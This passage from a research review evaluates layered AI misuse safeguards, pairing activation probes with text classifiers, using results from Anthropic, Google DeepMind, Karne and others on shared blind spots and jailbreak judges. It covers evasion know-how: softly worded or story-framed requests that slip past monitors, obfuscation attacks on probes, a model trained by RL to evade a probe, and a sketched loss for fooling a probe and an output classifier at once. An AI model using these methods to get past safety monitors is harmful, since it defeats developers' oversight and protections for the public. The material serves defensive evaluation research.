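The numbers are also too small to show that adding the probe made the system more robust. In an earlier campaign against a pair of text classifiers with no probe, red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7. Even if the new system were no better than the old one, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The two systems also guarded different models.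 The results better support the conclusion that Anthropic could use a much cheaper system without an obvious loss of robustness.

Bounty hunters may also miss attacks that better-equipped people can find. None of them found a universal jailbreak against the earlier pair of text classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later did. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Experts could also find a universal jailbreak against the system with a probe.

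### Google DeepMind's comparison

Kramár and colleagues studied a different pair, designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. One of their text classifiers is the same model, instructed to judge whether the prompt is such a request. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the text classifier had no special training for the task.

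The two had different weaknesses. The table gives their miss rates on five kinds of attack. The probe is the one Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmful request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful request placed among long passages of code | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that becomes harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
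| Harmful request combined with a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful request rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed far fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, but far more of the rewritten requests and gradually escalating conversations. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 6.7% for the probe.

This pattern suggests the pair should do better than either alone, but separate miss rates can't show by how much. For the requests rewritten as stories, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20.7%. If their misses were independent, it would be about 8.8%.

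Kramár and colleagues also tested the probe and Flash together, relying on the probe when its score was clear-cut and querying Flash on about 8% of cases. The combination had a lower error than either alone. Querying Flash much more often made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on some of the cases where its score was clear-cut.

The uncertainty ranges overlapped, however, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the results. Their error measure counts both missed attacks and false alarms, and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error does not necessarily mean fewer attacks got past both layers. The experiment also did not test whether a text classifier can catch a harmful answer after an attacker has fooled the probe, because both layers read only the user's input.

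Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". Their own "adaptive" test, which used requests rewritten as stories, was a fairly weak attack. One language model rewrote each request once, and another checked that Gemini's response was harmful. In early trials, the researchers gave the attacking model the results of its previous attempts, but this worked no better than starting over each time. A stronger attacker might do better against both layers.

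### Later evidence from deployed systems

Public information since January 2026 shows little about how much probes contribute to current safeguards. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic had rolled out its current filtering system earlier in the year. The filters on Claude Fable 5 were so strict that asking "What is protein?" initially switched users to a less capable model. The production system refused only 0.05% of queries in an earlier month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If Anthropic has since chosen stricter thresholds, the refusal rate and the share of attacks caught could both be quite different now.

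*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the safety organisation FAR.AI ran on several companies' models in June and July. The researchers tried 1,500 jailbreaks and looked for any that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 among 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 231 among 500 designed by an expert.

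Google uses probes in Gemini, but a test through the API can't show whether a probe screened these requests, or whether a probe or some other safeguard protected Claude. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of screening, based on text or activations, but they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic has also added a layer in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation immediately after it responds. This layer uses neither a probe nor a separate classifier. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It marks conversations for later review but doesn't block anything.

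These figures measure how often the self-assessment agrees with the other classifier, not how many harmful conversations the self-assessment catches that the classifier misses. The second number matters most when deciding whether to use both. The same problem arises whenever developers use one safeguard's verdicts to evaluate another.

### Shared training data may leave shared gaps

Anthropic trained its probe and text classifiers on data from the same source. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with, and uses it to generate training exchanges. The probe used about a quarter of these. If the rules leave out a dangerous chemical, or the exchanges leave out a way of asking for it, neither layer will have been trained on it.

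The probe is also linked to a text classifier through its training labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained it to reproduce the scores of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe reads. The probe could therefore learn that classifier's mistakes. Training on the original labels instead gave similar overall performance, but the probe might then have missed different attacks.

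Cunningham and colleagues point out that the probe's scores differed from the text classifier's despite the shared training data. Their point is reasonable because two systems can learn different things from the same examples when one reads activations and the other reads text. But they compared this difference with the difference between two text classifiers that had similar training and did the same job, so it is unsurprising that the probe differed more. A test on CBRN requests is also unlikely to reveal a gap in how Anthropic defines harm, because the constitution was written to cover the same subject.

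Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to training. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, and they note that even a perfect classifier is useless if an implementation error disables it.

The Gemini probe and text classifier don't share training examples, since the classifier works from written instructions. But both depend on the same model, because the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the text classifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. If that model doesn't detect that a disguised request is an attack, both layers may miss it. Both had their highest miss rates on requests rewritten as stories, which suggests that some wording is hard for both.

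## The view that both layers already miss the same requests

Karne argues that safeguards often share blind spots like the one for requests rewritten as stories, even when nobody optimises against a monitor. Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests that are worded bluntly and answer those worded softly, and monitors tend to flag and miss the same ones. Such a monitor mostly catches requests the model would have refused anyway. If a probe and a text classifier both work this way, many requests that get past the model's refusal training will get past both layers too.

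### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The indirect version only implies the aim, for example by asking how a character in a story might do something. The direct version names the action plainly, and the blunt version also spells out the harmful purpose. Two people checked 100 sets and agreed that nearly all the versions made the same request. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but often ranked the direct version as blunter than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

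The target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

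Karne then tested seven monitors on users' requests alone, without Gemma's replies. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. Four were text guards, which classify the text of the request. Two were probes on Gemma's activations: a linear probe on the last token of the request, and an attention probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily. The seventh, Latent Guard, also uses activations. It scores a request by how much more closely the request's activations match the average for harmful examples than the average for harmless ones.

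The recall figures below are for indirect requests, and the last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer form.

| Monitor | Reads | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
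| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. Both probes caught refused requests about 3.2 times as often as answered ones, a higher ratio than for any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

The requests Gemma answered might have been milder, which would also make them harder to flag. Comparing indirect and blunt versions of the same 647 requests gives better evidence that wording matters. The linear probe flagged 43% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%. However, the probe results come from a single target model. Karne repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, but only for the text guards.

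A probe can have this weakness and still have a high AUROC. The attention probe's AUROC on indirect requests was 0.92, but its threshold had to be higher than the scores of 99% of the harmless prompts, and most of the requests Gemma answered scored below that threshold. *Latent Undertow* found a similar pattern with ordinary typing errors. About three character edits per prompt lowered a probe's AUROC by only half a percentage point, but pushed malicious prompts below the threshold more readily than they pushed harmless ones above it.

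### What the monitors respond to

Karne also measured how far Gemma's activations pointed in a harmfulness direction, in standard deviations among harmless prompts. For the 344 requests, this measure was 3.8 standard deviations lower on the soft version Gemma answered than on the blunt one it refused. A similar measure inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 standard deviations on that model's own scale.

Karne tested whether bluntness affects the verdict by changing Qwen3Guard's activations directly and leaving the text alone. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. The same difference calculated from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Bluntness alone can therefore change this guard's verdict. Karne did not run the experiment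 on a probe, so the evidence for probes is weaker.

Other work suggests that probes do rely on wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still classed 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers reworded these versions, the probes classed most of them correctly.

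Activations might still contain information about harm that is hard to get from the text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models with 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. Some were harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, and others were harmless requests with violent-sounding words. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the guarded model refused, a median of 4.5%.

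At that rate, the models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts. A linear probe that read the end of the request also caught 32%, and a small neural network caught 36%. The same two kinds of classifier caught 33% and 35% when trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text.

Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts when it read the activations just before the reply, but its score there tracked whether the model refused. It caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the typical model refused and 18% of those the model answered. Such a monitor adds little protection beyond the model's own refusals, because it tends to miss the harmful prompts that the model answers.

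Mishra and colleagues' results on 750 persuasive requests show more directly how often both kinds of monitor miss the same prompts. Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 both let through 366 of the requests that Llama-3-8B answered and 568 of those that Qwen3-8B answered. But the researchers counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, so many of these shared misses may have done no harm.

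The same experiment also partly supports pairing. In all 15 models, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class ranked persuasive requests better than the matching embedding classifier did. Activations at the end of the request had no other clear advantage over embeddings.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited monitors that check whether a case breaks a written rule. One text guard correctly flagged data kept for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90, but it still flagged the case when the researchers removed the rule. A probe's average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule.

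The researchers then built cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone determined the answer. For example, keeping data for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but satisfies a rule to keep records for at least a year, while deleting it after 30 days does the reverse. Text guards and ready-made probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.85 on a sample of the cases.

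This suggests that both kinds of fast monitor respond to whether a case sounds like a violation. It supports Karne only indirectly, because the audit concerned regulation and some of the guards cannot take a rule as input.

### Two monitors on one false-alarm budget

If either monitor can block a request, the pair's false positive rate is

P(either flags) = P(A flags) + P(B flags) − P(both flag)

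Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag between 1% and 2%. To bring the pair back to 1%, a developer usually has to raise both monitors' flagging thresholds, and each then misses more harmful requests. The fair comparison is between that pair and a single monitor that also flags 1% of harmless prompts.

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. The best pair, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, contained no probe. It cut missed requests from 153 to 108 out of 344, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At the same false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. The table compares the best pair with several pairs that joined a text guard to an activation monitor.

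| Pair | Missed, each monitor at 1% | Harmless prompts flagged | Missed, pair held to 1% | Expected at 1% if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard | 108 | 1.8% | 163 | 149 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 118 | 1.8% | 190 | 192 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and attention probe | 116 | 1.7% | 201 | 203 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and linear probe | 129 | 1.8% | 218 | 215 |
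| WildGuard and attention probe | 162 | 1.7% | 205 | 186 |
| WildGuard and linear probe | 161 | 1.8% | 210 | 195 |

Stricter thresholds made both detectors miss more requests. The attention probe missed 259 of the 344 requests at a 1% false positive rate and 297 at 0.5%. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the number rose from 162 to 238. (Many of its verdicts change between runs, and a majority vote over three runs puts its count at 1% at 153.) When the two shared a 1% false positive rate, 201 requests got past both. The probe caught some requests that gpt-oss-safeguard missed, but too few to make up for gpt-oss-safeguard's stricter threshold.

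At 1%, no pair of monitors, blocking whenever either one flagged, did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven monitors combined this way missed 184.

### Weak on the same wording, but not always on the same requests

The last column of the table complicates Karne's conclusion that the monitors miss the same requests. Karne reports that in 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed more of the same requests than they would if their misses were independent, but the excess was often small. For the 12 pairs that combined a text guard with an activation monitor, the excess averaged about 7 requests out of 344. The pairs did badly mainly because each monitor missed so many of these requests on its own. Random variation in gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts may make its misses look more independent.

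Two monitors' misses can be almost independent among indirect requests and still be strongly correlated across a mix of blunt and indirect ones. Suppose half of all harmful requests are blunt and half are indirect. With the flag rates Karne measured, the linear probe would miss 31.5% overall and Qwen3Guard 30.5%. If their misses were independent across all requests, 9.6% would get past both. If their misses were independent only within each half, about 17% would get past both, because nearly all of the misses would be among the indirect requests.

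Karne also averaged the two monitors' rankings of each request, which is closer to how Cunningham and colleagues combined their classifiers. At a 1% false positive rate, the only pair that did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone was gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, which missed 133 requests. This comparison is demanding because gpt-oss-safeguard was the best of the seven monitors. For a developer who already uses Qwen3Guard, the relevant comparison is with Qwen3Guard alone, and averaging its rankings with the linear probe's reduced the misses from 245 to 225 at the same false positive rate.

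When a text guard was paired with an activation monitor, averaging did better than both members only if the guard was Qwen3Guard, whose number of misses was closest to the activation monitors'. Averaging in a much weaker monitor can worsen a strong one's ranking. This may explain part of the disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe was almost as good as the text classifier they paired it with. They also held their pairs to a fixed false positive rate, so allowing more false positives can't explain their favourable result.

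### Whether this applies to specialised monitors

One objection to Karne is that the test used open models and general-purpose monitors. The text guards cover many kinds of harm, and Karne trained the probes on 3,000 prompts from a general safety dataset. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each trained their probes for one narrow domain. A monitor that only has to recognise help with chemical weapons can learn the relevant materials and procedures, which matter however politely someone asks. Karne's rewriting model also refused 29 requests, most of them biological, so the test left out part of the domain that Anthropic's classifiers cover.

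Anthropic's classifiers also read the model's answer, which can help when an indirect question looks harmless until the model replies with instructions. Karne's results don't show how often a classifier that reads both the question and the answer would catch such cases, because the graders who rated the answers harmful saw the original request, and not necessarily the softer wording that Gemma had answered.

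Karne's own training experiment suggests that the weakness comes partly from the training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness raised its recall from 24% to 98% on held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered. The fine-tuned classifier also flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, but adding harmless examples at all three levels reduced this to 1.1% and left recall at 89%.

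Karne did not retrain any probes, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that training on better-matched harmless examples cut a probe's false-alarm rate on clean counterparts of attacks from 80% to 17%. This is encouraging, although the experiment was on prompt injection and the improvement was in false alarms rather than missed attacks.

More training data does not always help. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on the original harmful requests and on harmless prompts that sounded harmful, recall on the held-out indirect requests fell to 4%. Many of the harmless prompts used indirect wording, so the guard learned to treat that wording as safe. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probe on both attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them, but it still did worst on requests rewritten as stories.

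A text classifier can share the weakness to a lesser degree. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. At the same false-alarm rate as the other monitors, it caught 67% of the harmful prompts and 52% of those the models answered. But persuasive wording changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in their plain version.

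### A test that could reconcile the results

To reconcile Karne's results with those of Cunningham and colleagues, researchers could train a probe and an exchange classifier for one domain, then test them on requests at several levels of bluntness. They would keep only the cases where the model gave a harmful answer and let both monitors read the whole exchange. They could then count the cases both monitors missed and compare the pair with the better monitor alone at the same false positive rate.

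If both specialised monitors caught nearly all the softly worded cases, Karne's findings would mostly reflect general-purpose training and the decision to score only the request. If they missed many of the same cases, the advantage Cunningham and colleagues found in pairing monitors might depend on the kinds of attack in their collection. If they missed many cases but different ones, the value of the pair would depend on how much recall each monitor lost when the two shared a false-alarm budget.

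## How often text produced under obfuscation also passes a text classifier

Karne did not test the monitors against an attacker. When an attack is optimised to fool a probe, the value of adding a text classifier depends on the joint pass rate, which is how often harmful output gets past both. A literature search found no direct measurement of this rate under an obfuscation attack. Bailey and colleagues tested their harmfulness attacks only on activation monitors. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe and a text classifier together, but without an obfuscation attack.

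Filling this gap might not take much work. Bailey and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could regenerate the answers and run a text classifier on them. For now, the only way to get a figure is to combine results from separate experiments.

### An estimate from separate results

Take 100 attempts with an attack as successful as the best of Bailey and colleagues' embedding suffixes. A judge rates 90 of the answers harmful, and the probe catches none of them. If r is the text classifier's recall on harmful answers that got past the probe, then

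joint pass rate = P(the answer is harmful and the probe misses it) × (1 − r)

A text classifier with 95% recall would miss 4.5 of the 90 answers, a joint pass rate of 4.5%. One with 60% recall would miss 36. These recall figures are invented, but they show how much the joint pass rate depends on the text classifier. The probe adds nothing in this example, because the text classifier alone would catch the same answers.

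The calculation applies a recall measured on plain harmful text, so it assumes that the attack doesn't change how the text reads. This is plausible for the embedding suffixes because the search keeps the words of the prepared harmful answer fixed. The search therefore can't lower the monitor's score by using milder words, and its objective doesn't reward disguising the text.

Another experiment by Bailey and colleagues also gives the assumption modest support. They attacked monitors that detect when a small model is writing SQL, a language for querying databases. The monitors' recall fell almost to zero, but the researchers read the outputs and found that nearly all still contained SQL code. A text classifier for SQL would probably have caught most of them. The support is only modest because SQL has a distinctive vocabulary, which makes it easier to recognise than harm.

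The assumption could still fail because the model writes its own answer after the search ends, and the altered activations could change its wording. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), a model that learned to evade a probe also used HTML tags and punctuation much more often. It is unclear whether such changes would make harmful text easier or harder for a text classifier to catch.

The estimate is less precise when the probe catches some of the attacks, as generation-based probes did with token suffixes. Bailey and colleagues report the jailbreak rate and the probe's recall separately. Suppose an attack gets 60 harmful answers in 100 attempts, and the probe flags 30 of the attempts. The number of harmful answers that get past the probe could be anywhere from 30, if every flag falls on a harmful answer, to 60, if every flag falls on a failed attempt. Calculating the joint pass rate requires both verdicts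 on each attempt.

### When the judge reads the same text as the safeguard

The 90 answers in the example count as harmful because a judge rated them harmful. Bailey and colleagues' judge, StrongREJECT, rates answers by their text, so every success they count is an answer that at least one automatic grader can classify as harmful.

If a developer's text classifier were the same grader, applied to the same text with the same threshold, it would flag all 90 answers. The joint pass rate would be zero by definition, however the attack had changed the wording.

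A different threshold would change the joint pass rate without making it much more informative. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1, and Bailey and colleagues counted an ordinary jailbreak as successful if it scored above 0.5. A safeguard that used the same scores but flagged only those above 0.9 would miss every success between 0.5 and 0.9, so the joint pass rate would mostly reflect the gap between the two thresholds.

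This overlap is easy to miss because researchers use some models as both safeguards and judges. Llama Guard 3 is one of the safeguards Karne tested, and Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested it as a judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Even when the judge and the text classifier are different models, the judge's misses can make the probe and classifier together look more effective than they are. If an answer is disguised well enough that the judge doesn't recognise it as harmful, the experiment counts the attack as a failure. The classifier may well miss the same answer, but that miss isn't counted in the joint pass rate.

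Judges differ widely in how many harmful answers they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 outputs. One judge was a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

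| Judge | Recall on harmful outputs | Precision (share of "harmful" verdicts that match people's) | Share of all outputs rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The annotators rated about 45% of the outputs harmful. Depending on the judge, the same outputs would give an attack success rate from 3% to 53%. With the weakest judge, the experiment would exclude 94% of the harmful answers before checking whether the text classifier caught them.

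The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the specialised classifier and the others. Gao didn't tune the instructions, and larger models might do much better. The outputs also came from the HarmBench classifier's validation set, which may have favoured that classifier.

Using several judges has limited benefit because their mistakes overlap. Schwinn and colleagues compared four judges with human labels on an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs, and the judges were right only a little more than half the time. When three of the judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was typically right less than a third of the time. If a text classifier used as a safeguard makes similar mistakes, it will miss many of the harmful answers that the judges miss.

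### The judge's false alarms build up among the joint misses

A judge can also rate a harmless answer harmful, which makes the joint pass rate look too high. Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. By their counts, 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful. The paper's text swaps the percentages and calls 78% harmful, but it also reports that the number of outputs falls as the human harm rating rises, which fits the counts.

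The 22% figure shouldn't be applied to Bailey and colleagues' 90% jailbreak rate. One of the attacks in Schwinn and colleagues' test makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which creates many chances for the judge to make a mistake. Bailey and colleagues' suffix objective doesn't include the judge's score, so their search isn't directly optimized to exploit the judge's errors. But they used the same judge, so some of the outputs it counted as jailbreaks may have been harmless.

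Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the joint pass rate. Suppose that 81 of the 90 answers the judge rated harmful really are harmful and 9 are not. A text classifier with 95% recall misses about 4 of the 81. It also correctly passes most of the 9 harmless answers, say 8. The experiment then records 12 joint passes, but two-thirds of them are harmless answers.

Of all the answers the judge rated harmful, 90% were actually harmful, but this falls to about 33% among those that neither the probe nor the text classifier flagged. As the text classifier improves, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers that appear to fool both.

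Gao recommends correcting an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. In this example, that correctly reduces 90 successes to 81. But the judge's overall precision is not enough to correct the joint pass rate. The same correction reduces the 12 apparent joint passes to about 11, when the true number is 4.

### Why a deployed classifier may miss what the judge catches

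A judge in an experiment can also flag far more harmless text than a deployed classifier can, because its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's conversation. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier reached 97% recall while wrongly flagging about 16% of the harmless outputs. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The harmless outputs in Gao's test were responses to harmful requests, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary chat. But a developer who needed a judge to meet a limit like 0.1% would probably have to accept lower recall.

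The judge is also usually told what the attacker wanted. Gao gave each judge a plain description of the harmful behaviour along with the response, and Schwinn and colleagues showed their human labellers the original request, before any attack had altered it. A deployed output classifier receives no such description, even when the answer is written as a riddle, and an exchange classifier receives the request only in the attacker's wording.

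How often text passes also depends on when it is checked. A judge can read the finished answer, but a classifier that checks text as the model writes it has to act on an incomplete one. If the harmful details come late, the classifier may have nothing to flag until then.

The judge and the classifier may also define harm differently. StrongREJECT covers many subjects, whereas the classifiers Cunningham and colleagues describe detect only help with CBRN weapons. If an obfuscation attack produced advice on committing fraud, a weapons classifier should not flag it, so counting it as a miss would not help measure how well the classifier detects help with weapons.

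Researchers also disagree about how much help an answer must give to count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the answer was full of caveats or contained code that wouldn't run. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answer. A vague answer that neither the probe nor the text classifier flags could therefore count as a successful attack under the first standard but not the second.

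A specialised deployed classifier may be more accurate on its subject than a general-purpose judge and catch harmful answers that the judge misses. An experiment that keeps only the answers the judge marks as harmful would not count these catches.

### Attacks that contain no text

An input classifier, which reads only the prompt, can't be tested on embedding suffixes because they contain no text. Replacing each vector in the suffix with the nearest real token would produce a different attack, which might not work on the model. Researchers also can't pass the vectors directly to the classifier, because it is a separate model that represents tokens with different vectors. Giving the classifier the request without the suffix would only measure how well it recognises a plain harmful request.

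An exchange classifier takes the request and the answer as input, but it still can't process the embedding suffix. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, its input would be a plain harmful request followed by a harmful answer, which is about the easiest kind of case to recognise. An attack made of real text might disguise the request or contain words that happen to cause a classification error. Tests with embedding suffixes could therefore make an exchange classifier look better than it is.

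Token suffixes allow a fuller test because every kind of text classifier can process them. They may also be easier to detect, because Bailey and colleagues' search didn't require them to read naturally. An input classifier might flag a suffix as odd even if it didn't classify the request as harmful.

Bailey and colleagues' backdoored model is another option because its prompts are ordinary text, made up of a plain harmful request and a trigger phrase. Its compliance rate is 94.9%, so if a probe caught nothing and an output classifier had 95% recall, the joint pass rate would be about 4.7%. An input classifier might stop many of the requests before the model answered, but that depends on how well it recognises plain requests and has little to do with the hidden activations.

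### How to measure the joint pass rate

A direct test would use an attack made of real text and optimised only against the probe. Before running it, researchers would set thresholds for the probe and the text classifier on the same harmless conversations, then keep them fixed, as Karne did. They would also run a control attack on the same requests, using the same kind of search without the term that lowers the probe's score. For every attempt, they would record the judge's verdict and whether the probe and the classifier each flagged it.

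The table shows what such a test might find, using invented numbers.

| Result | Control attack | Obfuscation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 900 | 800 |
| Both layers flag | 838 | 14 |
| Only the probe flags | 44 | 2 |
| Only the text classifier flags | 17 | 666 |
| Neither flags | 1 | 118 |

The joint pass rate rises from 0.1% in the control to 11.8% under obfuscation, partly because the probe's recall on harmful answers falls from 98% to 2%. The text classifier's recall also falls, from 95% to 85%. If it had stayed at 95%, the classifier would have missed 40 of the 800 harmful answers, and the joint pass rate could not have exceeded 4%. Most of the joint passes would therefore come from a change in the answers, even though the attack never targeted the text classifier.

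Without the control, researchers could not tell whether obfuscation had changed the text or the classifier was already weak. They should also compare the two attacks on the requests where both succeeded, because obfuscation might succeed more often on requests whose answers are harder to classify. The classifier's recall would then fall even if obfuscation did not change how a given answer reads.

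The judge should be a different model from the text classifier, preferably with different training data, and it should be given the original request and the whole answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a good grading method, in which language models write a rubric for each dangerous question and check how many of its points the answer meets. A rubric makes the verdict depend more on useful detail than on whether the text sounds dangerous. The attack should not use the judge's scores to choose its answers, since it could then succeed by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

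People should read every answer that the judge rated harmful but neither the probe nor the text classifier flagged, because the judge's false alarms are concentrated there. They should also read a random sample of the answers the judge rated harmless, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, to avoid spending most of their budget on obvious refusals, so their data can be used to estimate its false alarms but not the harmful outputs it missed. Removing obvious refusals before sampling the answers rated harmless would reduce the amount of reading needed.

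The test also needs to be large. If 1% of harmful answers get past both the probe and the text classifier, a test with 300 harmful answers would still find no such cases about one time in 20. The 20 requests in Bailey and colleagues' token attacks would be far too few. The answers should also come from many separately optimised suffixes, since 300 answers produced with one universal suffix might all share the same quirks.

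Researchers could make the results more useful by publishing the scores for every attempt. Karne released the monitor scores, compliance labels and harm grades for each request, so others can count joint misses at different thresholds. With the same data from an obfuscation attack, developers could calculate the joint pass rate at the false positive rate they can accept for their own service.

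## Whether one attack can be aimed at both layers, and what it costs

The attack in the test described above is optimised only against the probe, so its answers get past the text classifier only by chance. An attacker who knew about both layers would optimise against both, but a literature search found no published attack that does this. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other combinations of defences, and from measurements of how evading one layer affects the quality of a model's answers.

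### A third term in the objective

Bailey and colleagues' attack minimises a behaviour loss plus a weighted loss for the probe's score. To aim it at an output classifier as well, an attacker would add a third term:

L_beh(M(x)) + λ × L_obf(R(x)) + μ × L_text(M(x))

As before, M(x) is the model's output and R(x) is its activations. The new loss, L_text, is small when the text classifier gives the output a low score, and μ sets its weight relative to the other two goals. When μ is zero, the attack reduces to the one on the probe alone.

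A low combined score doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, because each monitor has its own threshold. Suppose both monitors flag any score above 0.5. An attempt that scores 0.05 on the probe and 0.85 on the classifier fails, while one that scores 0.45 on each succeeds, even though both totals are 0.9.

The probe's term restricts only how the model computes its answer, while the text classifier's term restricts the answer's words, which are what the attacker wants. A perfect text classifier would by definition flag every answer that gives harmful help, so no input could make both the first and third terms small. The same doesn't follow by definition for a perfect probe, which could exist only if all harmful activations had something in common.

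An attacker can exploit the mistakes of real text classifiers in two ways. One is to have the model disguise its answer so that the attacker can understand it but the classifier doesn't flag it, which tends to make the answer worse. The other is to keep the answer in plain words and include extra text that makes the classifier err, which leaves the useful part intact. The goals of getting a harmful answer and getting it past a text classifier therefore partly conflict, but an attacker can achieve both.

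### Why the text term gives no direct gradient

The probe's score changes smoothly with the numbers in an embedding suffix, so a white-box attacker can compute the score's gradient. The gradient shows how to adjust all the numbers at once to lower the score fastest.

The text classifier can read a word only after the model has chosen it. Suppose the model always writes its most probable next word, and gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. If a small change to the suffix makes the split 59% to 41%, the model still writes the same word and the classifier's score doesn't change. The score changes only when the second word overtakes the first, and then it jumps. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the suffix.

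If the model instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, the classifier's average score does change smoothly:

average score = Σ P(y | x) × T(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the answer y, and T(y) is the classifier's score for that answer. The sum covers every possible answer, so in practice an attacker has to estimate it from samples. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, scored 0.9 and 0.1, and writes the first one 70% of the time, the average score is 0.66. Lowering the 70% to 69% lowers the average by 0.008, but each sampled answer still scores either 0.9 or 0.1, so it would take about 2,100 independent samples just to reduce the random error in the average to 0.008. Better statistical methods need fewer samples, but the estimate is still noisy, and each sample requires generating a whole answer.

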